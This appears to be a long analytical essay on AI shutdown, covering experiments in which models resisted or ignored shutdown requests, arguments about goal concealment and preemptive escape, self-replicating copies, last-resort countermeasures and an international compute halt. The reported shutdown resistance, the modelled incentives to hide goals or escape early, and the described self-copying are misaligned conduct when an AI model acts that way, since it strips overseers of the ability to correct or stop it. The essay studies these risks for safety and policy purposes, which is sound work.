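- Any system capable of doing harm must first pass through a level at which it can reach the button but can't yet do harm.
- Developers must build and test a system at that level before they build anything stronger.
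- That system must press the button at once.
- People must then stop making stronger systems.

If each of these four had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time. The last may be the weakest, because a company whose product keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and try again, until the product no longer shuts itself down in time.

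A system given the goal of being shut down might also pursue that goal in the wrong way. It could manipulate people into shutting it down, an objection that Soares and colleagues raised and that Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious than it looks. It could delay while it made sure that nobody would ever restart it, or create other systems to help. Conitzer adds that a system might reach the shutdown button only after years of use, when society could no longer manage without it. He presents the idea as an extra layer on top of other safety methods and warns against relying on it. Developers would still have to give a system one goal reliably, but that goal is far simpler than everything people care about.

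### Would a system resist in a catastrophe?

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems will resist shutdown in some situations. But he says no one has shown that they are likely to resist when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe and people have asked them to stop.

The argument from instrumental convergence has gaps. Staying in operation helps with a given goal, but a system may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that may count against staying on. An existential catastrophe would also obstruct many goals. For example, a misaligned system that depended on people to run power stations and make chips would be worse off if it destroyed humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* identifies another gap in the argument. Avoiding shutdown leads to catastrophe only if the system concludes that it must completely disempower humanity to stay on.

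In his answer to Thornley, Thorstad distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, and that people would object to 90% of disastrous plans and 5% of harmless ones. If someone objects, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to about 15%. If it has any preference against disasters, this could easily be enough to make it stop.

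A different theorem concerns situations that a system never met in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar show that for any goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of its rewards gives a goal that favours carrying on. If training makes every goal that fits the training data equally likely, shutdown can be the favoured option at most half the time, and less often as the number of alternatives grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that current models generalise in much the same way as people do. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even though no one ever taught them about albino snakes. He seems right that the assumption is too strong, but models could still generalise wrongly about shutdown, which may be rare in their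 training.

These replies counter the claim that theory alone proves shutdown difficult. They are less reassuring if alignment has already failed, because several of them rely on the system caring about people's wishes or welfare. Thorstad says that anyone who assumes it doesn't care has to defend that assumption, and that a system that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would ignore their urgent warnings and destroy them. That is fair, but if alignment is hard, nobody can reliably tell how close a given system is to the second kind.

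### What experiments have found

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told each one partway through that it was about to shut down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers instructed them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

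Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested whether the models had simply misunderstood their instructions. When they made the instructions clearer still, the resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they explained the reason for the shutdown, even though a more capable system was going to replace the model. Thorstad concludes that much of the original result came from unclear or unexplained requests. He also points out that this was one study of one task, in which carrying on did no harm.

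*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks. It inserted a shutdown request into recordings of real or simulated work and let the model check that the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, no model complied every time. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with software developers.

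Without a way to check the request, most models complied less often. In a separate test, some models also stopped for false requests that the researchers had planted in the data they were reading. The results for the command-line tasks were:

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the request | Failed to stop when it couldn't | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
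| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that refuses an unverified request may be doing the right thing, since the request could be an attack. On these tasks, Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify the request, and almost never stopped for a false one. This supports Thorstad's view that unclear requests explain a lot of apparent resistance. It also suggests that a practical off switch needs authentication, which would reduce the danger of forged shutdown orders.

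Confusion doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer conversations, about 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up a little under 1% of all the developer conversation tests. In some of them, the model agreed to stop and merely chose the wrong response, but in others it prioritized unfinished work.

A 0.3% chance of ignoring a shutdown request is small for a single model, but it adds up across many. If OpenAI had asked 1,200 agents like those in the July attack to shut down, and each had that chance of ignoring the request, about four would have kept running. OpenAI could then have asked again or cut their power from outside.

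None of these tests involved a catastrophe, and a model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour. More seriously, a misaligned model might recognise a test and comply until resisting mattered. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges had more trouble recognising their tests when the tests came from real conversations, so better tests are possible. For now, low rates of resistance are good evidence that current models rarely resist ordinary requests, but weak evidence about a system that was planning to resist.

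### Reasons to hide or act early

A system that expects to be shut down can act before the order comes. Stuart Russell, in a passage that Conitzer quotes, expects AI systems to "act preemptively to preserve their own existence". Thornley's third theorem makes a version of this precise. An agent with any patience will, in some cases, accept a worse result now to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

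Suppose that hiding its real goals would reduce a system's chance of being shut down from 50% to 20%, and that each later period of operation is worth 1 to the system before discounting. If it values each period half as much as the one before, the future is worth 1 in total, and it would give up at most 0.3 to hide its goals. If it values each period 99% as much as the one before, the future is worth 99, and it would give up almost 30. Developers want patient systems because long projects require patience, so the most useful systems could be the most willing to hide their goals by behaving well for months.

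A system that hides its goals makes it harder to notice the danger, which is the first step of a shutdown. Hiding is also easy, since the system may only have to do its job properly, whereas open resistance risks exposing it.

A good off switch could provoke a misaligned system into acting sooner, even though acting early is riskier for the system. Suppose it has one chance to escape its developer's control, and failure would lead to its shutdown. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of being shut down anyway, an escape attempt is worth making as soon as the odds of success exceed 10%. If it were hard to shut down, and the chance of shutdown were only 20%, it would wait until the odds of success exceeded 80%.

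This doesn't mean people would be safer without a switch. In the second case the system acts less desperately because it already has an 80% chance of getting its way. The switch makes matters worse only if the system would be harmless if left alone, or if a hurried attempt would do more damage than a patient one. An early attempt by a weaker system is also more likely to fail, and a failed attempt would give people a very clear warning.

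Developers can give a system less reason to resist shutdown by keeping its weights instead of deleting them. Lieu's bill would require companies to do this for models they shut down, though its purpose is to preserve evidence. A system that expected to run again some day would have less reason to prevent a shutdown than one that expected deletion. Whether this would influence a real system is unknown, and someone could steal the stored weights of a dangerous model.

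### How closely the two failures are linked

If developers fail to align a system, whether they can still make it accept shutdown depends on why alignment is hard. If human values are too complicated to specify, developers could still train something simpler, such as stopping on request or not caring how long a run lasts, and a system with bad goals might have a working off switch. If instead training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers reward, and they can't tell from a system's behaviour what it has learned, choosing a simpler goal would help much less. The system could fail to learn to accept shutdown as easily as it fails to learn anything else, and still pass every test.

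Suppose these two explanations are equally likely, and a misaligned system would accept shutdown 90% of the time under the first and 30% under the second. It would then accept shutdown 60% of the time overall. In that case, knowing that alignment had failed would be a reason to trust the switch less, but not to give up on it.

In the remaining 40% of cases, people would have to stop a system that resists. If outside measures worked in half of those cases, the overall chance of stopping the system would be 80%, the same as in the earlier example of five uneven steps. But a system capable of resisting might also have prepared for those measures, such as by copying itself elsewhere. If the measures worked in only a tenth of those cases, the overall chance would fall to 64%.

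## Stopping copies beyond the developer's reach

If a system does not shut down when ordered to, someone has to cut off its power, chips or network connections. The difficulty depends mostly on where the system is running.

### In the developer's data centres

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that switching off an AI system in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", because someone could pull the plug or block its internet access. But large models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). The developer and its cloud providers know which ones, however, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutting them down fairly straightforward. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research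 models in July, but it was searching its own infrastructure and found the mistake within a week.

Cutting the power to a data centre also stops its other customers' work, and they may sue. Vermeer said that it may never be rational for the people in charge of a switch to use it if they aren't liable for the damage caused by not using it. Making them liable would bring the danger a company accepts closer to what society should accept.

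### On other people's machines

An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. The model may run in the developer's data centre while the harness runs somewhere else. If OpenAI cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another American company's model, or to a Chinese one if no American model is available. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code spread over several computers, so Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it.

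That is a good description of an agent with dangerous instructions. Nguyen goes further, saying that a model without a harness has no personality, so it can't be rogue. This seems wrong for a misaligned model. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, different models responded very differently to the same kind of request, so some of the danger can lie in the weights. In that case, the developer can remove the main problem by cutting off its model, as long as nobody else has a copy. Someone still has to revoke the agent's passwords and check what programs it left running, which could take weeks if it had access to thousands of customers' systems.

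### Copies that run independently

The developer loses the ability to shut a system down if someone steals its weights or the system copies them to outside computers. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case, in which the copies run in a few data centres that authorities can locate and switch off. In the pessimistic case, they run on home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding them all may be impossible.

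*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported in May that several models could break into a server and copy themselves onto it. However, the servers in these experiments were vulnerable, and *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found significant obstacles to making copies that last.

A copy can be a problem even when it isn't running. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities relax their emergency measures. He distinguishes containing a system, which stops it from acting, from neutralising it, which makes it safe to turn everything back on. The surest way to neutralise it would be to keep the affected networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he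 doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

### What a copy needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher says an escaped system would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies to operate on a global scale, though it might survive locally with fewer of these. Without capable robots, it would need people to repair power lines and replace broken chips. Barnett and colleagues suggest making it harder for such a system to get help, for example by having cloud companies, financial services and freelance work sites check that their customers are human. They also suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue systems.

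The need for chips seriously limits the largest models. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. That would take at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, or at least 42 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. If those cards were in different homes, the model would have to pass data over ordinary internet connections for every word it produced. Gruetzemacher expects long delays in such a network, so a copy might survive there without being able to do much.

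This limit doesn't apply to smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in the May experiments, has 27 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, which is common, they take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit on one gaming graphics card. Today's models of that size are weaker than the best large ones. But if the number of weights needed for a given ability halved every year, a 27-billion-weight model would match today's trillion-weight model in a little over five years. If it halved every six months, this would take about two and a half years. Defenders would also have better models by then, so each copy might be less of a threat, but it could hide on far more computers.

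### Models that anyone can download

Copies of an open-weight model leave the developer's control without any escape or theft, because anyone can download them. If the developer withdraws the model from a site such as Hugging Face, every existing copy still works without the developer's servers or permission. Owners can share their copies and retrain them to remove the safeguards. A government could order cloud companies to stop running the model, which would prevent most large-scale use, but it couldn't recall the copies on private machines.

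The time to act is therefore before release. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting open releases. They think protecting closed models' weights from theft still needs significant work, and that no one has yet built even a working prototype of a model that runs only on approved hardware.

Open models also limit what shutting down closed ones can achieve. Suppose open models trail the best closed models by six months. If every closed developer withdrew a dangerous capability on the day it appeared, the public could get it from an open model about six months later. If the developers took four months to notice the danger, roughly as long as Anthropic took to disclose its earliest breach, only two months would remain before an open model had the capability too. The open models wouldn't be harmless in the meantime. If task length doubles every four months, models six months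 behind can already handle tasks about a third as long as those the best closed models can handle.

The gap might widen after a shutdown, because open developers learn from closed models. But it might shrink if customers and investors moved to open developers. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, told USA Today that a US kill-switch law could make foreign competitors more attractive.

### Last resorts

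In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered how to fight a system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He evaluated three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth produces a pulse that causes high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse would produce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. But one explosion would exceed three quarters of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may offer better protection than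 most, so the attack could wreck the power grid but spare some of the targeted computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a region would probably be better where the targets are known.

**Internet shutdown.** The largest network operators could make nearly the whole internet unreachable by no longer announcing routes for data, but many of them are outside the United States. The US government would have more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

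Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because the internet has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect, and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. Any of these methods could disrupt banking, emergency services and industry. They would also leave existing copies running and make it harder for people to coordinate the search for them.

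One kind of **specialised AI tool**, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would hunt for copies of the system and delete them. These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options, and defenders could run them on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other two, though he calls them highly speculative.

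If alignment is hard, a safe hunting program would also be hard to build. Vermeer says it would have to be aligned or stay under human control, yet be capable enough to defeat an opponent without those restrictions. Developers who could reliably build such a program would probably not have lost control of the first system. The digital vermin might be simpler to build, but people would have to remove them afterwards, and a built-in kill switch would give the rogue system a way to disable them.

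Combining the measures might help, but it isn't clear in what order. Vermeer suggests releasing the AI tools first and then restricting the internet. Gruetzemacher would contain the system first, because the tools can't immediately cut off its power or chips, and then use them to remove the remaining copies. But the tools need a network connection to reach the copies, so a thorough internet shutdown would also obstruct the tools.

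Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a system that has spread worldwide. He excluded local measures and those that require long negotiations, so his paper doesn't show that a prepared group of countries would fail. He says earlier planning could allow many local and national responses at once, which might do more good and less damage than one drastic act by the United States.

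### Making infrastructure harder to attack

If people can't remove every copy, they can try to limit what the remaining ones can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even an AI system far more capable than any person would have to obey physics and mathematics. For example, it couldn't read a message encrypted with a truly random key that is as long as the message, unless it got the key. They want defences that take time and computing power to break and make an attack more likely to be noticed, though they don't expect perfect protection.

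Gruetzemacher suggests that robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, with the check built into the hardware, and that power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no hacker can bypass. He also wants reserves of food, medicine and power so that society can survive its own emergency measures, which would make a shutdown less harmful.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already beaten many of these defences. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached equipment that was not connected to outside networks. The commentary adds that security upgrades can take years and that there is too much to protect, including weapons, water supplies, food and self-driving cars. A system that invented a new kind of weapon could also avoid the protected targets.

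Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, in case an AI system persuades or deceives one of them. The commentary considers this one of the stronger ideas. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of persuading any one person, and each decides independently. Its chance of persuading all three guards at a facility is 0.8%, so it would need about 125 attempts on average, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm. But if the system approached the guards at a thousand such facilities at the same time, it would probably get into about eight before the warnings spread. The defence works much better if people act on the first report.

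Hardening has one advantage over every kind of shutdown: it doesn't depend on who runs the system or where. It would help against both an open-weight model on a criminal's computer and a model that escaped from a laboratory. Gruetzemacher calls it politically easier than slowing AI down, but admits it is unclear who could manage such a large project. Hardening is probably a good supplement to an off switch, but to replace one, it would have to keep working against every later and more capable system.

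### How quickly a shutdown becomes expensive

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a system is operating independently but hasn't yet set up backups. During this period, authorities might still be able to stop it by disconnecting one data centre. Once it has backups, they might have to shut down parts of the internet, and eventually power supplies, which could endanger billions of people.

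In an example with invented figures, the number of copies doubles every day and investigators have an independent 99% chance of finding each one.

| Days since the escape | Number of copies | Chance of finding them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 92% |
| 6 | 64 | 53% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.6% |

In July, tracing the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents took nine days. Real copies would eventually run short of suitable computers, and one survivor might be too slow to matter. But the table shows why a search can still fail even if it is very good at finding individual copies.

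Developers can delay an escape by limiting how fast data can leave their systems. Copying out the trillion-weight model's 1,000 gigabytes takes a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. The limit protects small models much less, since 27 gigabytes of weights would take only six hours to copy out at the slower speed.

Acting early also requires much less certainty that the danger is real. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, suppose that disconnecting one system costs $10 million and has an 80% chance of preventing the disaster. This is worth doing if the chance of real danger is above 1 in 80,000. If officials wait until copies have scattered, they may have to shut down a country's networks at a cost of $500 billion, with only a 20% chance of success. Even if the danger were certain, the shutdown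 would prevent an expected $200 billion in losses, less than half its cost. Only a much larger catastrophe, such as human extinction, could justify it.

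## Keeping frontier development halted

After a dangerous system is shut down, its developer still has the engineers, data, chips and methods that produced it, and rival developers may have most of the same things. A replacement trained the same way would probably have a similar flaw. Unless frontier development also stops, shutting down the system gains little more than the time someone needs to build a comparable one.

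A developer that halts alone delays the frontier by at most its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and pauses for two years. A rival catches up after six months, carries on, and is eighteen months ahead when the pause ends. The world has gained six months, and the company most willing to stop has lost its influence over what happens next. A pause by the company in third place might not delay the frontier at all.

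The same limit applies to countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the mildest case of hard alignment described at the start, researchers needed three extra years, so an American pause would provide about a sixth of the time they needed.

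A short national pause could still be useful as a first step. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could use its lead to negotiate a wider halt, and that by stopping first it would show other governments that it takes the danger seriously, because stopping is a sacrifice. The company pauses of 2026 were too brief for this.

### Building the switch before deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher want states to build the off switch now and decide later whether to halt. Their main reason is that the infrastructure could take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of danger might be unable to stop when it wanted to. They also expect the switch to attract more support than a halt would. A government that doubts the danger of misaligned AI might still want to keep powerful models away from terrorists or check what a rival is building.

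Barnett and Scher imagine three stages if states did use the switch. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, then pause frontier work for months or years, and use the pause to prepare a moratorium that could last decades. Narrow AI tools, such as those for medical research, could continue.

Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it chooses to. That aim may be uncontroversial, but the means of achieving it are contentious. They include a register of every large group of chips, open to foreign inspectors, which is intrusive even if nobody ever calls a halt.

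Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. With a light touch, companies make most of the decisions, and MIRI's *Summary* describes this as similar to the situation in April 2026. Under a threat of sabotage, rival states hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack it. The last two columns of the table give Barnett and Scher's own risk ratings.

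| Course | Who could halt frontier development | How they could lose that ability | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | A coalition of states | Secret projects, or members leaving | Low | Low |
| US national project | The US government, but only at home unless it wins the race | A rival catches up, or the project's own AI escapes control | High | High |
| Light touch | Each company, for its own work | Chips and powerful open models spread | High | Medium |
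| Threat of sabotage | Rival states, by force | Projects become better hidden or better defended | Medium | High |

Barnett and Scher prefer the off switch because the national project and the light touch both depend on someone solving alignment during a race. A national project would have a switch of sorts, since one government would control the work, but using it would mean giving up the race that motivated the project. They admit that their plan is hard to carry out and is "not a complete strategy", and they give it the same medium risk of locking in a bad political order as the light touch.

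These ratings are judgements by people who favour one of the options, and the low ratings apply to a halt that works. A halt that collapsed amid accusations of cheating could start the kind of race they rate as most dangerous.

### The machinery of a halt

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement that shows what a worldwide halt would involve. It relies on only a few factories being able to make the chips that frontier training needs.

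**Locating chips.** Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Officials would search using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and tips from insiders. Data centres with 100,000 such chips are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

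Inspectors would then check whether the chips in data centres were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. At first they would need ongoing physical access. They could measure a building's power use, or limit the connections between chips, since large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could insist that the chips be switched off, which is much easier to verify.

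**Compute limits.** The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban would cover training runs that companies already do, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using older models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. A group of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could stay outside a declared facility, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

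Before a run that needed approval, inspectors from both the United States and China would examine the code on site, and either country could refuse permission. Members could also demand to inspect a suspicious site, as they can under the treaty banning chemical weapons. The START I nuclear treaty, which took effect in 1994, is another precedent. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years.

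**Restrictions on research.** A limit on compute is of little use if researchers keep finding ways to get more capable AI from less compute, so the draft would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. Larger permitted runs could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for officials to interview. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because people can develop new ideas without a building or electricity use that inspectors could detect.

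Members of the agreement would refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and as a last resort they could disrupt a project themselves.

**Renewable licences.** A regulator could also enforce a halt partly through the chips themselves. Each chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, which the regulator would have to renew every few weeks. To call a halt, the regulator would stop renewing licences. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on staggered dates, half the chips would stop within about 15 days and the rest within 30. The scheme would work even on chips that nobody could find, provided their owners couldn't disable the check. Officials would also have to keep choosing to let the chips run, whereas they usually have to act to stop them. But someone who stole the regulator's digital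 key could license forbidden chips, and a fault in the licensing service could stop hospitals' computers along with the laboratories'.

Some of these techniques are available now. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of each in 2025, and the table below draws mainly on their ratings.

| Part | What states could use now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipment tracking, visits to known data centres | Chips that securely report where they are |
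| Monitoring data centres | Inspectors, cameras, external measurements | Reliable software or chip-based checks on each task |
| Compute limits | A count of training operations | A way to predict what a model trained below the limit can do |
| Inspections | Methods borrowed from arms control | An agency with trained staff and a right of entry |
| Restrictions on research | Interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers | An agreed definition of forbidden research |
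| Enforcement | Sanctions, export controls | Agreement on what to do when those fail |
| Renewable licences | Weaker security features, within months | Tamper-resistant chips, and a trusted body to issue licences |

Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based controls their lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype exists. Scher and colleagues, relying on an estimate by Onni Aarne and others, expect that developing controls a capable state couldn't secretly defeat will take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven.

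Requiring licences only for new chips would be easier, but all the old chips would still work without them. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip needed a licence, about nine tenths of that power would then be under control. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of uncontrolled chips, not their share of the total.

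### How a compute limit wears away

The agreement's compute limit becomes less protective if researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability currently needs 100 times as much compute as the agreement permits. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the permitted compute becomes enough after ln(100)/ln(*g*) years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the permitted compute is enough |
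|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.1 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 1.12 times | 41 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. The other rates are assumptions, included to show how much depends on this number. The faster ones could apply if AI systems take over much of AI research, which Scher and colleagues worry would speed up the search for efficient methods. At the threefold rate, the limit would fail at about the time secure licensed chips might be ready.

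Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and others estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A single discovery of that size would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4, perhaps without warning.

The agency in charge could respond by lowering the limit. Cutting it to a tenth would gain about two years at the threefold rate, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and keeping the same margin would mean reducing that number to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to check ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want and doubt is possible.

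A halt could slow these gains, because it would ban much of the research and leave researchers who worked in secret with few chips for testing ideas at scale. Barnett and Scher add that ideas may become harder to find, and that the best methods may remain secret within the companies that discovered them. But they also ask whether a shortage of compute might encourage people to look for more efficient methods. Nobody has observed a worldwide halt, so the size of either effect is a guess.

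The bottom row of the table covers more pessimistic interpretations of hard alignment. For the limit to last about forty years, efficiency could improve by only 12% a year, a tiny fraction of the historical rate. A compute limit without strong controls on research would therefore gain a few years.

### A sudden jump when the halt ends

Critics of pausing AI often argue that chip production and research would continue during a halt, and that developers would use all the accumulated progress at once when it ended. If the supply of compute grew tenfold during a two-year halt while efficiency tripled each year, developers could immediately train with the equivalent of 90 times as much compute as before. Without the halt, they would have built intermediate systems first, and people might have noticed problems in the weaker ones.

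The objection is right that the size of each step matters. But the 90-fold increase would have arrived within the same two years anyway, and the halt would have given safety researchers two more years. The trade is worthwhile if they learn more in that time than they would have from watching the intermediate systems.

States can also reduce the jump by including research in the halt, which would leave fewer new ideas waiting to be used. Demand for chips might fall if nobody could train larger models with them, although companies would still want chips to run existing models. Barnett and colleagues also consider a moratorium on making AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily because the factories are large, fragile and few. If the supply of chips stayed constant and efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the jump after two years would be a little over twofold.

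When governments agree to end a halt, they could lift restrictions in stages, for example by tripling the compute limit every six months and testing the new systems before each increase. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions only after alignment research had a years-long record of success, and they suggest that a single, internationally monitored project build the next systems.

This only works while governments still control the process. If the agreement collapses, everyone has a reason to use their stored chips before anyone else does. The objection is therefore much stronger against a fragile halt than against one that ends as planned, and it is a good reason not to let large stocks of chips build up during a halt.

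### Cheating, war and concentrated power

Verification might miss a hidden group of 1,000 H100s, the size that Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could find. Such a group would pass the draft's upper limit in about 12 days, but it would need a little over three years of continuous work to reach 100 times that limit. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of finding it each year, it would have a one in eight chance of surviving three years. If efficiency gains cut the required compute to a third, the job would take about a year, and the chance of escaping detection would rise to one in two.

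States might also leave the agreement or break it openly. Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept down the number of states with nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built the weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. The world has so far survived those failures, but a single misaligned superintelligence might cause an existential catastrophe.

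Suspicion alone could end a halt. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may one day weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who wrongly thinks the other side is cheating could choose to abandon the agreement. A change of government could also end a halt, and Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to be sturdier than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after three years.

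The draft is also vulnerable to deadlock. Its governing council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of the technical agency could lower a compute limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Because efficiency gains would make repeated cuts necessary, either country could make the limit less effective over time by withholding its approval.

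Enforcement could lead to war. Sanctions might persuade a small country, but attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed one could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher's low rating for the risk of war seems reasonable if the great powers are cooperating against a weaker country, but much less convincing if one of the two founding members breaks the agreement.

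Finally, a government could use a system that tracks chips, training runs and researchers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up with its power. That reply is strongest if alignment is manageable. If alignment is hard, nobody would control the superintelligence, and the case for surveillance rests on the catastrophe it might prevent. That could well justify it, depending on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the halt would prevent it. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting each agency's authority, having several countries share control and being open about how officials use their powers.

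### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way of holding back AI that needs much less trust. Under this scheme, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence, each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher describe how a state might begin with cyberattacks or corrupted training data and escalate to destroying data centres. States have sabotaged weapons programmes before, as in the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

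For the threat of sabotage to work, a state must notice a dangerous project and be able to stop it before it succeeds. Suppose a project takes 12 months, and a rival needs five months to discover it and three to prepare an attack. The rival has four months to spare. If efficiency gains cut the project to four months, it will finish before the rival knows it exists. Efficiency gains therefore weaken the threat of sabotage, just as they weaken a compute limit, and without a treaty there are no inspectors to help the rival discover the project sooner.

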